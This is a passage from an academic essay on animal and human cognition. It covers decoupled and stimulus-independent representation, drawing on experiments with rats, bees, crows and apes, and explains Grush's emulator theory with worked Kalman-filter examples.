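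A rat might also pass by reversing all its habits once one of them stops working. To rule this out, the experimenter could train a control group for which the chain switches to delivering food but the lever delivers nothing. Hungry rats in both groups would have the same reason to switch to the chain, so a general tendency to reverse should affect both groups equally. If the rats that had got water from the lever pressed it more when thirsty than the control rats did, this would be evidence that they had learned where the water was.

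Storing facts separately from motives becomes more useful as an animal has more of each. With ten cues and five motives, a table of pairings needs fifty entries. If the meaning of one cue changes, up to five entries become wrong, and the animal has to correct each one while it has the relevant motive. An animal that stores the fact separately needs to learn about the change only once.

### Predictions without simulation

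A rat could pass the swap test without imagining what would happen if it pressed the lever. One way to do this is with a successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 in work on reinforcement learning. An agent of this kind stores, for each act, how much it can expect to be in each future state afterwards, giving less weight to later states. It separately stores how much each state is currently worth. It then calculates the value of an act *a* by adding up, over all states *s*,

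*V*(*a*) = Σ *M*(*a*, *s*) × *w*(*s*)

where *M*(*a*, *s*) is the stored expectation of state *s* after act *a*, and *w*(*s*) is what that state is worth to the agent now.

Suppose pressing the lever opens a left drawer containing food, and pulling the chain opens a right drawer containing water. The next state has a weight of 1, and each later state has 0.9 times the weight of the one before it. The lever then has an entry of 0.9 for food and 0 for water, and the chain has the reverse. If the agent is hungry, food is worth 1 and everything else 0, so pressing has a value of 0.9 and pulling has a value of 0. If it is thirsty, the two values are swapped. If the food has made it ill and is now worth −1, the value of pressing falls to −0.9 before the agent has pressed the lever again.

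Such an agent would therefore pass a devaluation test. It would also pass the swap test because it updates its expectations from whatever follows an act, whether or not it wanted the result. Pressing the lever while hungry would teach it to expect water from the lever. But it only combines stored expectations with current values, and never goes through the steps from the press to the water.

This method fails if something changes partway along a route. An experimenter could swap the contents of the drawers and place the agent directly at each open drawer, without letting it use the lever or the chain. The agent would learn that the left drawer leads to water, but its entry for the lever would still predict food, so it would pull the chain when thirsty. An agent that worked through the steps would connect the lever to the left drawer and the left drawer to water, and would press the lever.

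Devaluation and the swap therefore test for response-independence. Passing them shows that an agent can combine stored information with current motives, but not that it has used a model offline.

### How common is decoupling?

Papineau uses R-O learning to argue that Sterelny's conjecture about great apes puts decoupling too late. In the chapter on preferences, Sterelny rejects Dickinson's explanation of rat behaviour in terms of high-level reasoning. He prefers an associative explanation in which rats have fairly fine-grained drives and their learned responses depend on whether those drives are present. Papineau accepts this explanation but counts it as R-O learning, so he concludes that rats are capable of decoupling in his sense.

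Sterelny could answer that responses which depend on drives need only a table of pairings, but the control group in Adams and Dickinson's experiments makes this answer difficult to sustain. A rat might, for example, press when it sees the lever and has an appetite for one particular food, and stop when illness removes that appetite. The rats in the experiments were hungry throughout training and presumably had an appetite for both foods. If each appetite were merely a cue for pressing, losing either one should have reduced pressing by about the same amount. Losing the appetite for the earned food reduced it more, so the rats had apparently registered which food the lever brought.

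It is harder to say how far beyond rats this extends. Spurrett thinks many animals, including some insects and other invertebrates, plausibly have preferences, by which he means states that represent expected reward. But an animal can have such preferences without representing facts separately from motives, because it might simply store a table that pairs each combination of cue and need with a value for each act. Papineau warns against assuming that decoupling is widespread even by his own criterion, since in many animals each perceptual pathway may serve only one behaviour.

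Christensen holds that decoupling is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. Walmsley describes this as the claim that Sterelny's most complex form of control evolved as early as the nervous system. Christensen also objects that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, does not capture what is belief-like about a representation.

A hypothetical worm shows how both charges could be true. Suppose several cues of nearby food raise the level of one chemical in the worm's body, and this chemical slows its crawling, speeds up its swallowing and makes it lay eggs. The level of the chemical tracks food robustly, and its function is not to control any one behaviour, so it seems to meet Sterelny's definition. But it is not much like a belief, because the worm cannot combine it with other information to reach a conclusion, and may not be able to use it beyond those three fixed effects.

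Sterelny could reply that the three effects are really one complex response, the worm's way of settling down to feed. That may be right, but it requires a principle for counting responses, which the definition does not supply. According to Walmsley, the philosophers Kathleen Akins and Pollon argue that Sterelny's simplest control system cannot explain much of even the most basic behaviour. Their criticism raises a related difficulty, because it also shows that control often involves continuous coordination, with no sharp boundary between input and output. If we cannot always say where one response ends and another begins, breadth will be difficult to measure even in simple animals.

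In his defence of Sterelny, Walmsley adds continuous coordination to the account and says more about the stages between simple and complex control. A defender could also concede that many animals have states with several effects, and that the number of effects increases gradually. The defender would then have to give up the idea that response breadth alone marks the beginning of belief, and say what else a belief-like state needs.

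Papineau suggests that the important change comes when an animal represents causal information explicitly, so that it can use it in open-ended inference. He is unsure whether this has happened in several lineages or only in recent hominids. Christensen (2008), in *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*, looks for the change in model-based representation. He observes that researchers often define cognition as whatever behaviour associative learning cannot explain, but do not agree on what kind of representation marks its emergence.

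Either proposal would make the threshold more demanding, but the threshold would then depend mainly on inference or the use of a model, rather than on decoupling as Sterelny intended. He could instead keep his emphasis on breadth and say, as he did about Dickinson's other experiments, that the rats used their knowledge of the lever only for pressing. We might ask whether a rat could also use that knowledge to predict that food will arrive when another rat presses. Breadth of use is a reasonable standard, and it may well exclude most animals. But it comes in degrees, and Sterelny's definition doesn't specify how many uses are enough.

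## When is a representation free of the present stimulus?

A rat that uses what it knows about a lever only when it wants the food may still be unable to think of the food unless it is near the lever. Some philosophers hold that an animal dependent on its surroundings in this way is not yet thinking, however varied its responses.

### The snake, the cat and the chimpanzee

Some behaviour, such as moving towards light, needs only the information from an animal's sense organs. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, uses the word "representation" only for what adds to that information. A bird that sees an object as food has added the assumption that it can swallow the object, which could be wrong. Millikan uses the word more broadly and counts the state that makes a cockroach run as a representation.

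Gärdenfors borrows an example about snakes from the zoologist Sverre Sjölander. A snake uses sight or heat to strike a mouse, smell to follow the wounded mouse, and touch to find the mouse's head before swallowing it. Even if the mouse dies in plain view, the snake follows the smell trail to reach it. Each sense controls one stage of the hunt and shares no information with the others, so Gärdenfors concludes that the snake has no unified representation of a mouse. A cat combines what it sees, hears, smells and touches. It expects a mouse that runs behind a curtain to come out the other side, and it will wait outside a mouse-hole when it can't sense a mouse at all. Gärdenfors infers that the cat has a central representation of the mouse, which is at least partly independent of any one sense.

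Gärdenfors calls a representation "cued" if it stands for something in the present situation or was triggered by something in a recent one. One of his examples is a cat that hears a crunching sound in a closet and comes to believe there is a mouse inside. He also counts delayed responses as cued. In a typical experiment, an animal watches someone hide food under one of several cups, has to wait, and then chooses a cup. It can't see the food while it waits, but its representation of the food's location began when it saw the food being hidden.

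A "detached" representation doesn't need a present stimulus to trigger it. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves from it, and goes back to fish for termites. He thinks we can't explain this behavior unless the chimpanzee has a detached representation of a stick and its use.

This case is doubtful by Gärdenfors's own definition, however. The chimpanzee had just been at the hill, and if it had fished there many times, the hill could have made it think of a stick, just as the crunching sound made the cat think of a mouse. Danón (2022) describes a better example in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*. Observers in the Goualougo Triangle have recorded chimpanzees arriving at termite nests with tools they had already made, including one kind of stick for puncturing the ground and another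 for fishing. These chimpanzees apparently prepared for the task before they could see the nest, although hunger or a familiar path might still have prompted them.

Gärdenfors allows for degrees and different types of detachment, and his account of planning shows how some of an animal's representations can be detached while others are not. To plan, an animal must have detached representations of its goal and of the actions needed to achieve it. But a hungry chimpanzee needs only a cued representation of its hunger, because it is hungry now. To deliberately save food for tomorrow, it would have to represent a need that it doesn't have yet. In 1995, Gärdenfors knew of no evidence that any species other than humans could do this, though Danón cites later researchers who credit some animals with plans for the future. Gärdenfors excludes squirrels because they keep gathering food even after someone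 has filled their stores.

### Recombining thoughts without being prompted

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp makes a related distinction in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), but she starts from the structure of thoughts. Gareth Evans had proposed a "generality constraint" on thinking, under which anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a conception of. For example, a person who can think that John is tall, and who has the concept of being hungry, must be able to think that John is hungry. Evans made an exception for predicates that don't suit their subjects, as in the thought that a number is hungry, but Camp rejects this exception.

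The constraint specifies which combinations a thinker must be able to form, but not what forming one requires. Camp distinguishes two ways to satisfy it. In "causal-counterfactual" recombination, a creature would think that *a* is *G* if the right stimulus appeared. In "full-blown" recombination, it can put the thought together by itself.

Honeybees show how far a creature can get with causal-counterfactual recombination alone. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in front of other bees. The length of each straight run in the dance corresponds to the nectar's distance, and the angle of the run to gravity corresponds to its direction relative to the sun. Suppose, hypothetically, that a bee can tell apart 36 directions and 20 distances. By combining any direction with any distance, it can represent 720 places, including distant ones it has never visited. But it combines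 a particular direction with a particular distance only when a dance has done so first. According to Danón, specific stimuli seem to be the only triggers for these representations, so the bee can't wonder whether there might be nectar behind the barn.

A creature can therefore be free of the present stimulus in one sense, by being able to represent something absent, without also being able to think of it unprompted. Camp calls creatures that lack the second ability "passive reactors". She does not credit them with concepts in the full sense, because she takes concepts to be abilities that a thinker can actively recombine. The bee doesn't meet this standard even though it can represent many places, because something else always determines which one it represents.

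The dance alone does not prove that bees are passive, though. A bee that has already visited a patch of flowers might return without watching a dance. To show that it was still reacting passively, we would have to find what prompted the trip. Danón acknowledges that it is hard to show that a species *can't* do something.

Instrumental reasoning is one way to get beyond passive reaction, and it does not require language. In later work with Eli Shupe (2017), Camp describes an instrumental reasoner as an agent that pursues a goal by identifying another state of affairs that would help bring it about. This intermediate state is neither actual nor desirable in itself. For example, an ape may want fruit that hangs out of reach, and there may be a box across the yard. The ape does not sense that the box is under the fruit, because it isn't, and does not want it there for its own sake. If the ape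 moves the box because it has worked out that this would help, it must have supposed that the box was under the fruit.

To suppose something, the ape must also keep its representation of the box under the fruit separate from its representation of where the box is now. If it confused the two, it would try to climb onto a box that wasn't there. Camp and Shupe call a representation "decoupled" if an agent can hold it in mind this way. They think there is substantial but not conclusive evidence that rodents, corvids and primates reason instrumentally. Trying out a series of such steps on a model requires more than supposing a single step.

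### What can "unprompted" mean?

Every thought has a cause. Someone may plan a holiday because a colleague asked about it or because it started to rain. Requiring that nothing outside the agent set off the thought would be too strict, because it would rule out a person answering a question or a language model answering a prompt, whatever the answer contained. It would also be too lenient, because a change in hormone levels might start a squirrel gathering nuts without any outside trigger, and that would not make the squirrel capable of stimulus-free thought. Camp allows for this by counting hunger and thirst as stimuli. In her view, a creature with only basic cognition can think about whatever would immediately satisfy a current need, but that is still a passive reaction.

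A more precise test is whether the state would have been different if the world had been different. Sims (2019), in *Coupling to Variant Information*, suggests that a mental state depends causally on something in the environment if the state would not have arisen without that thing, and would have been different if the thing had differed in some way that the agent can register. In his example, a player in a game looks at a disk, keeps an image of it in mind, and compares the image with disks on the other side of a table. Once she has formed the image, breaking the disk would not change the image, so the image no longer depends on the disk.

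A mental image can be independent of what it depicts and still be affected by other sensory input. Sims cites experiments by Keogh and Pearson in which people imagined a pattern and then saw two competing patterns, one in each eye. Imagining a pattern normally makes people more likely to see that one. In people with good imagery, a brighter background during the imagining weakened this effect.

Sims's test shows whether a representation is independent of an object, but it doesn't show what the bee lacks. While the bee is on its way to the nectar, the dance is over and the bee can't sense the flowers yet. If someone cut the flowers down, the bee's representation would stay the same. Under Gärdenfors's standard, the player's image of the disk is also cued, because she has only just looked at it.

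Danón asks instead what the trigger indicates. A stimulus indicates a state of affairs to an animal if the two are causally or statistically linked and the animal has learned the link or can follow it innately. Dark clouds can indicate a storm that hasn't arrived, and a dance can indicate nectar that the bee can't see. On this basis, Danón divides each of Camp's two types of recombination in two.

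| Type of recombination | What the animal can represent | Does it need a stimulus that indicates this? | Danón's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow causal-counterfactual | What is the case here and now | Yes | Shorebirds judging the danger from a predator they can see |
| Broad causal-counterfactual | Also what is past, future or distant | Yes | Bees following a dance |
| Lean spontaneous | What it has experienced or represents innately | No | Apes remembering hidden food |
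| Robust spontaneous | Also combinations that are new to it | No | Crows and rooks bending wire into hooks |

The shorebirds are avocets and stilts. Parents with eggs respond more aggressively to gulls, which eat eggs, than parents with chicks do, and parents with chicks respond more aggressively to herons, which eat chicks. These responses are subtle, but as far as anyone knows, the birds represent these dangers only when a predator is nearby.

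Danón's idea is a good basis for a definition, but it needs a further condition, because a memory could come to mind at random, without a stimulus that indicated it, and still not show the active control Camp has in mind. The most defensible reading is therefore that an agent can think of something unprompted if it can do so when nothing it senses or has just sensed indicates that thing, and if it does so because the thing bears on what it is trying to do or find out. A question can start such a thought. If someone asks how you would get home if the bridge were closed, the question doesn't indicate that the bridge is closed or contain the route you come up with.

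This reading concerns what an agent is able to do, not what prompted each thought. When a person sees smoke and thinks of fire, the smoke prompts her thought, but she could also have thought of fire while planning a camping trip. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, shows why this matters. When someone looks at a tomato and thinks "that is red", her thought depends on the tomato being there, but it is still a thought. Requiring every thought to be free of the stimulus would exclude much ordinary thinking.

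It also explains why familiar tasks are poor evidence. If an animal has solved a problem many times, the problem itself may have become a cue for the solution, as the termite hill may have for Gärdenfors's chimpanzee. Danón's example of lean spontaneous recombination has a similar weakness. Martin-Ordas and colleagues (2010) let great apes watch an experimenter hide a frozen juice and a grape in two of three places. The apes preferred the juice, but it melted within an hour. They chose the juice after five minutes and the grape after an hour. Danón takes this to be spontaneous recall, since nothing in view indicated where the food was. By Gärdenfors's standard it looks more like a delayed response, because the apes had seen the food being hidden and were choosing among the same places. Their choice changed with the delay, so they did more than hold on to a single choice, but having learned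 to pick the grape after a long wait might be enough to explain that.

An animal's response to a new problem is better evidence that its representations are free of the present stimulus. Weir and colleagues (2002) gave two New Caledonian crows a choice between a straight wire and a hooked one. The crows needed a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. When the male took the hooked wire away on the fifth trial, the female tried the straight wire several times without success, then bent it into a hook and got the food. She did this again on most trials in a later series. She had no experience of bending wire, so Danón concludes that she combined her ideas of the wire and of a hook in a new way.

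However, the crow had recently encountered hooked wires, and wild New Caledonian crows make hooks from other materials. Rooks provide stronger evidence. Bird and Emery (2009) gave four hand-reared rooks a straight wire and the same sort of bucket, and all four made hooks and got the food. They had not encountered hooked wire before, and rooks do not use tools in the wild. Bird and Emery attribute the rooks' success to insight. The ability may not be common. In a similar study of Goffin's cockatoos, only three of thirteen birds succeeded, none of them on the first trial.

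### Concepts that an animal can't use freely

Peter Carruthers argues that bees and other invertebrates have concepts. On his account, a bee can think that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, and also that the hive is 200 metres north of the nectar. A bee that had flown south to some flowers could use the second thought to get home. If the same elements occur in both thoughts, bees have representational parts that they can rearrange. Carruthers also relaxes the generality constraint, so that an animal can have concepts even if it can combine them only in some ways.

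This is a reasonable defence against the charge that bees can't combine *enough* of their concepts. But Camp's complaint about passive reactors would apply even to a bee that satisfied Evans's constraint completely, if it formed each combination only when a stimulus indicated it. Even if Carruthers is right that bees have concepts in a modest sense, they may not be able to think of anything unprompted. Danón accepts both points because she regards having concepts as a matter of degree.

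Quilty-Dunn denies that having a concept requires any ability to use it independently of stimuli. Camp treats concepts as mental abilities, whereas Quilty-Dunn, following Jerry Fodor, treats them as symbols stored in the mind. He argues that if we explain an animal's ability to reason by the symbols it has and the operations it performs on them, it would be circular to define those symbols by that same ability.

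Quilty-Dunn's most effective argument starts from Camp's concession that trauma or a strange chemical reaction might prevent someone from combining her concepts without taking the concepts away. He asks why the same could not be true of a healthy animal whose mind happened to work that way. Suppose an animal uses a symbol for dogs whenever it sees one. Keeping the symbol active when no dog is there would take more working memory than the animal has, so it never thinks about absent dogs. Now suppose we insert a chip that only increases its working memory, and it starts to think about absent dogs. The chip did not give it the concept of a dog, so it must have had the concept already.

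Quilty-Dunn takes this reasoning to an extreme. A species might inherit a symbol that was useful to its ancestors but that none of its members can now retrieve. In his view, those animals would still have the concept, because having a concept is just storing the right kind of symbol.

A defender of Camp could say instead that an animal has a concept if it has a state that it *could* use freely, given enough memory and whatever else it lacks. Quilty-Dunn replies that this gives up the reason for defining concepts by abilities, which was to connect concepts with observable behavior. The reply seems right, but it is also awkward for him, because an irretrievable symbol is even further from anything an animal does.

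Quilty-Dunn therefore needs another kind of evidence, which he finds in the structure of perceptual representations. He argues that when we follow an object with our eyes, we use a representation with one part that picks out the object and other parts that attribute properties to it, much as a sentence has a subject and a predicate. Kibbe and Leslie (2019) hid two objects from six-month-old infants, one after the other. The infants seemed to notice when the first object hidden had changed from a ball to a human head, but not when it had changed to a different ball. They had apparently remembered what kind of thing was hidden after forgetting the details of how it looked. Quilty-Dunn concludes that a concept such as *human* can be part of a representation in infants too young to reason with it.

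He uses an experiment by Mody and Carey (2016) to show that these structures exist before logical inference does. Children saw an experimenter hide one sticker in cup A or cup B, and another in cup C or cup D. The experimenter then showed them that A was empty. A child who reasoned that the first sticker must be in B should choose B, while one who merely crossed A off a list of four possible places would choose B only a third of the time. Children aged two and a half failed this test, but from about age three they passed. A grey parrot, Griffin, has also passed it.

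This supports Quilty-Dunn's claim about inference, but it is weaker evidence about freedom from the stimulus. A child of two and a half can ask for a toy in another room, so she can think of absent things, whatever abilities she lacks. The six-month-olds are a better example, but they had just seen the objects they were representing, and their failure to show unprompted thought in this experiment is not evidence that they are incapable of it.

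If concepts are symbols, the memory chip shows that an animal can have a concept without being able to use it freely. Camp could give up the word "concept" and lose little that matters here. Before it gets the chip, the animal can recognise a dog, but it can't consider in advance what to do if it meets one. To tell whether an agent thinks, we mainly need to know whether it can use its symbols to consider such situations in advance. Quilty-Dunn's argument also implies that the step to free thought could be small, since an animal that already had the right kind of symbols might need only more memory.

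### Does thinking about absent things require an inner stand-in?

So far, both sides have assumed that an animal that thinks about something absent has an inner representation of it. Some philosophers reject this assumption, which John Haugeland's definition of representation makes explicit. He says a system represents if it coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present, it does so by having something else stand in for that thing, and the stand-in belongs to a more general scheme of representation. A scheme is roughly a system in which other stand-ins could stand for other things in a similar way.

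Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used this definition in 1994 to challenge philosophers who wanted to explain cognition without representations. They accepted these philosophers' examples, such as simple robots that respond directly to their surroundings, but called them unrepresentative. They called other problems "representation-hungry" because these concern something absent, which sends the agent no signal, or something abstract, whose signals have little in common. The category of things the pope owns is abstract in this sense, because a ring and a robe look nothing alike.

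One of Clark and Toribio's examples concerns macaques. A high-ranking female tends to support monkeys that groom her, so it is wise not to fight them. Macaques avoid such fights long after the grooming is over. They thought an inner record of rank and past grooming was needed to explain this, at least until someone came up with a better explanation.

Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, replies that the challenge depends on a false presupposition, because the information an agent needs about an absent target may be available elsewhere in the environment. He describes a traveller, Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She can't see it from the airport and has no mental map of the city, but she can get there by following signs, looking at metro maps and asking people.

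This reply is strongest when the environment contains such aids or traces, and Facchin shows how common they are. Expert bartenders line up different glasses in the order customers asked for drinks, so they don't need to remember it. Some wasps leave a chemical mark where they have searched, and can tell from it that they have been there. Robots with no memory have learned to choose the correct turn in a maze by letting an earlier signal affect how close they are to a wall. The macaques may not need a record of past grooming either. Monkeys that groom each other tend to stay close together, and signs of dominance are often so clear that untrained people can read them.

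Facchin also argues that an abstract target doesn't require an inner representation. A neural network learned to distinguish rocks from mines by their sonar echoes, although no single feature of the echoes separates them. The network had no hidden layer, which is where philosophers usually look for representations, so the echoes must have contained enough information for the task.

In almost all these cases, however, something present indicates what is absent, as the wasp's mark and the bartender's glasses do. So Facchin's examples are good reason to doubt that broad causal-counterfactual recombination always needs an inner stand-in, but they provide little evidence about unprompted thought.

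The signs don't explain everything about Benedetta's journey. She follows the signs to the metro and ignores the ones to the toilets, but on another occasion she might do the opposite. Facchin considers this objection and points to a robot cricket that finds males by their song. The robot doesn't need to represent which sounds are relevant, because it is built to be deaf to everything else. The same explanation wouldn't work for Benedetta, because the cricket has one fixed interest in sounds, while her interest in the same signs depends on where she wants to go. She had the cathedral in mind before she saw any signs for it.

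Facchin also takes the presupposition to be more general than Clark and Toribio need it to be. He argues that environments do not *typically* lack the information agents need, and he sets aside dreaming and untriggered memories as exceptions. But Clark and Toribio were challenging the claim that *no* cognition involves representations, and a few cases in which the environment lacked the information would be enough to make that claim premature. Facchin can fairly reply that he is not defending the claim himself, and that anyone who posits a representation must show that there is one. Even so, the challenge remains for the exceptional cases.

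His further argument does not depend on how rich the environment is. Many scientists who believe in representations say that the retinal image is ambiguous, because a ball could produce the same image as one twice as large and twice as far away. They also say that signals from a moving body arrive too late to control the movement. If so, seeing and moving would be representation-hungry by Clark and Toribio's definition. But Clark and Toribio accept that simple robots see and move without representations, so their opponents have already met the challenge.

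This shows that "absent or abstract" is too broad a description of the hard cases, but it doesn't make those cases any easier. Clark and Toribio say that counterfactual reasoning still needs an explanation, and a robot that copes with delayed signals from its legs doesn't provide one. Facchin does cite attempts to explain pretence, imagination and decision making without representations.

Facchin's approach has the most difficulty when an agent considers something new that isn't the case. Before a rook bends a wire, there is no hook in the tube and no trace of one. The wire and the bucket are in view, and the rook may just push the wire about until it looks useful. In that case the wire guides the bird, and his approach works well. But suppose the rook bends the wire because a hook would lift the bucket. Then something inside the bird must differ depending on whether it is aiming at a hook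 or at some other shape, and that difference must guide the bending before there is a hook to see. This would satisfy the first two parts of Haugeland's definition. To show that it also satisfied the third, we would have to give the rook other problems that called for other shapes.

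## What does it take to test a hypothesis offline?

A rook that bends a wire into a hook because a hook would lift the bucket must first think of a hook and predict what it would do. An emulator, or forward model, makes these predictions, and an agent can use it with or without acting.

### How an emulator predicts a movement

A fast reach leaves little time for feedback. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on a 1999 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and Rick Grush, gives 200 to 500 milliseconds as the minimum delay before the brain can use signals from a moving limb. Yet people seem to correct their reaches within the first 70 milliseconds. To explain this, Clark and Grush propose that the brain makes these early corrections with predicted feedback.

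*The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) describes how this could work. The brain sends a motor command to the muscles and a copy to an emulator. The emulator uses the copy and an estimate of the body's current state to predict the movement's sensory results. It could be a large look-up table of past commands and their results. It could also be a model with a part for each important property of the body, such as the angle of the elbow, whose parts affect one another as those properties do. Either could guide a familiar movement.

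Sensation then corrects the prediction. Grush describes this with a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to estimate the state of a system from noisy measurements. In the first of its two steps, the emulator predicts the state at time *t* from its previous estimate and the command:

*p*(*t*) = *V* × *x*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

Here *x* is the estimated state, *V* describes how the state would change without a command, and *e* is the change the command should produce. In the second step, the system compares the prediction with what the senses report, *s*, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the report. In the simplest case, where the senses measure the state directly, the correction is:

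*x*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) + *K* × [*s*(*t*) − *p*(*t*)]

The number *K* is the gain. If it is 0, the senses have no effect on the estimate, and if it is 1, the estimate becomes equal to the sensory measurement.

Grush compares this to navigating a ship. The crew projects the ship's position on a map from its last estimated position, its speed and its heading, then takes bearings on landmarks or stars. If the bearings are imprecise and there are no unpredictable winds or currents, the crew should rely mainly on the projection, which means using a low gain. If the bearings are good but the currents are unpredictable, a high gain is better because it gives more weight to the bearings.

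For an emulator to run offline, the gain must be zero, so that the senses do not correct it, and the motor command must not reach the muscles. Grush proposes that this is how people imagine moving.

### A walker who misjudges her stride

Suppose a woman walks down a straight corridor. Her emulator predicts that each step will take her 3 feet, but her steps are only 2.5 feet long. The table compares her actual position with two estimates. One relies on prediction alone, and the other uses a gain of one half to correct each prediction with an exact observation.

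| Steps | Actual position (feet) | Estimate with gain 0 | Error | Estimate with gain ½ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.94 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10.47 | 0.47 |

Without correction, the error grows by half a foot with every step, reaching 2 feet after four. With correction, each step adds half a foot to the error and each observation then halves the total, so the corrected error stays below half a foot. If the walker knew her observations were exact, she could use a gain of 1 and have no error. A gain of one half suits someone who expects her observations to be about as unreliable as her predictions.

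If she took three steps with her eyes shut and then opened them, her error would rise to 1.5 feet, then fall to 1 foot after the fourth step and 0.75 after the fifth. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan found a similar pattern in 1995, in an experiment Grush describes. People moved a hand they could not see and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone, and the overestimate grew as the movement lengthened from half a second to one second, but shrank for longer movements. On Grush's account, the early estimates rely almost entirely on uncorrected predictions, and feedback begins to improve them after about a second. Because the participants were moving their hands, this is evidence that people use an emulator while they move, but it does not show that they can run one offline.

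Running offline requires both changes. Suppose the walker stands still with her eyes open and imagines walking, but keeps the gain at one half. Each imagined step moves her estimate forward, but her eyes then pull it halfway back to where she is standing. After four imagined steps, her estimate is only 2.8 feet, and it would never go beyond 3 feet. To imagine reaching the end of the corridor, she must stop her senses from correcting the emulator.

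But this also removes the correction that kept her error small. Suppose a light switch is 10 feet away, and she wants to decide how many steps to take towards it in the dark. Her emulator predicts that three steps will take her 9 feet and four will take her 12, so she chooses three. She ends up 2.5 feet short, although four steps would have taken her exactly to the switch. The longer the sequence she rehearses, the more this kind of error can mislead her.

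It will not always do so. If she is choosing between a 24-foot corridor and a 36-foot one, she will expect to take 8 steps or 12, when she would need about 10 or 15. Both estimates are wrong, but she still chooses the shorter corridor. An inaccurate model can be good enough to compare options if its errors affect all of them in the same way.

### Is an emulator decoupled during movement?

Clark and Grush think even an emulator that guides a reach contains a simple kind of inner representation. The emulator's state stands in for a position the arm has not reached yet, so there is no constant physical link between the two. They call the state a decouplable surrogate.

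Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, replies that this prediction is part of the movement. It is one step ahead of the next feedback, but it depends on the current command and the latest feedback. As Gallagher points out, Clark and Grush concede that an emulator's states in basic motor control cannot be fully decoupled from what is happening in the environment. They reserve "full-blooded" for internal representations that can be fully decoupled.

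Gallagher is right that predicting the next moment of a movement is not offline use. The prediction starts from a posture the agent has just sensed and helps control what the agent is doing now. The emulator runs without correction from the senses until feedback arrives, but the arm is already moving, so a bad prediction leads to a bad start to the reach.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands offers a weaker standard, by which a state is decoupled if it can misrepresent. Suppose a cricketer points his fingers up to catch a ball when he should have pointed them down. For Rowlands, the movement's failure to track the ball is all the decoupling we can reasonably require. Gallagher objects that someone who imagines a catch is also decoupled from the ball but isn't misrepresenting anything. If being wrong were enough for decoupling, the cockroach that runs from a slammed door would have a decoupled state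 too.

The same circuit might still run offline at other times. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Body Language*, a review of Rowlands's book of the same name, accepts that memory or imagination might use a decoupled emulator, but adds that the emulator would then no longer be part of controlling a movement. That seems correct, so we need to know what else an agent can do with its emulator. *Computational Thinkers* allows that a creature might have a forward model that only ever runs just ahead of its actions, but draws the important line between such creatures and those that can also run the model offline. The slides quote Grush's 1997 criterion that an agent is cognitive if it can selectively couple to either the real environment or a model of it, in order to reason about what certain actions would do.

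Grush used "representation" more strictly in 1997 than he and Clark did two years later. According to *Representation 1*, a set of course slides on his theory, he distinguished presentations, which carry information about their targets, from representations, which an agent uses offline to try out actions. By that definition, a circuit that ran only during movement would contain no representations. The slides suggest that presentations might become representations when an agent takes them offline. This would help explain what an offline state is about, because it would already have been causally connected to its target.

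### Five requirements for an offline test

Grush's criterion mentions reasoning about what actions would do, which is more than running a model offline. To test a hypothesis offline, an agent must meet five requirements:

1. It forms a candidate, such as an action or a claim, without carrying out the action or accepting the claim.
2. It predicts what would follow from that candidate.
3. It assesses the prediction against a goal or against something it already knows or believes.
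4. The assessment makes a difference to what it does or believes.
5. It keeps what it is supposing apart from its record of what is so.

An emulator of the body can receive only motor commands, so it can try out only movements. People consider much more varied candidates. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, argues that research on concepts has focused on how people categorise a stimulus and has neglected thinking that starts with a thought. In one of his examples, a climber has read a tip about attaching a toothbrush to a telescopic pole to clean bird droppings off a high ledge. The tip prompts him to imagine doing this, and he realises two things it did not mention: the brush would need to stick out at an angle, and dirt might fall in his eyes.

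In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) explains offline thinking by how concepts connect thoughts to specialised systems. A concept such as *brush* can combine with almost any other concept to form a thought, and it also gives access to information in systems for seeing, moving, navigating and evaluating. These systems normally respond to the world, but a thought can make them run offline. Shea treats this kind of thinking as the central case and observes that people do much of it when nothing requires an immediate response.

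A candidate does not come with a prediction of its consequences. Grush argues that Jeannerod's inhibited motor system would not provide one by itself, because a motor command is an instruction to the muscles, whereas an imagined movement includes something like the feeling of the limb moving. Something must convert the command into that feeling, and he argues that if the body is not moving, it must be an emulator. He compares imagining a movement to sitting in a flight simulator, where a pilot's actions change the instruments and the view. If the controls were connected to neither a simulator nor an aircraft, the pilot could move them in the same way but would not learn where the plane would have gone.

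The prediction must also be about the right candidate. Someone who wonders what would happen if a man bit a dog, but imagines a dog biting a man, has tested a different hypothesis. Shea raises this problem for his own theory, because a list of the concepts *man*, *dog* and *bite* does not determine which scenario to imagine. He proposes that a concept's role in a thought restricts what information it contributes, so *dog* contributes different information when the dog bites than when it is bitten. He presents this as a sketch and notes that several computer models that combine concepts successfully do not explain how this works.

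To assess a prediction, the agent needs something to compare it with. The walker compares 9 feet and 12 feet with the distance to the switch. Shea describes a shopper at a fish stall who imagines sea bass with squash and dislikes the idea, then imagines it with fennel and thinks it might work. Grush (2002), in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, suggests that people choose among motor plans in this way, by assessing the imagined outcome of each. He cites Johnson's finding that people predict fairly accurately which grips on an object will be comfortable. This fits Grush's suggestion, although people could also have learned from experience which grips are comfortable, without imagining each one.

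A test can meet the fourth requirement without changing the agent's mind. A walker who was already going to take three steps may imagine them, find the result satisfactory and take them. She has still tested her plan, but only if a bad result would have led her to choose something else.

### Keeping a supposition apart from the facts

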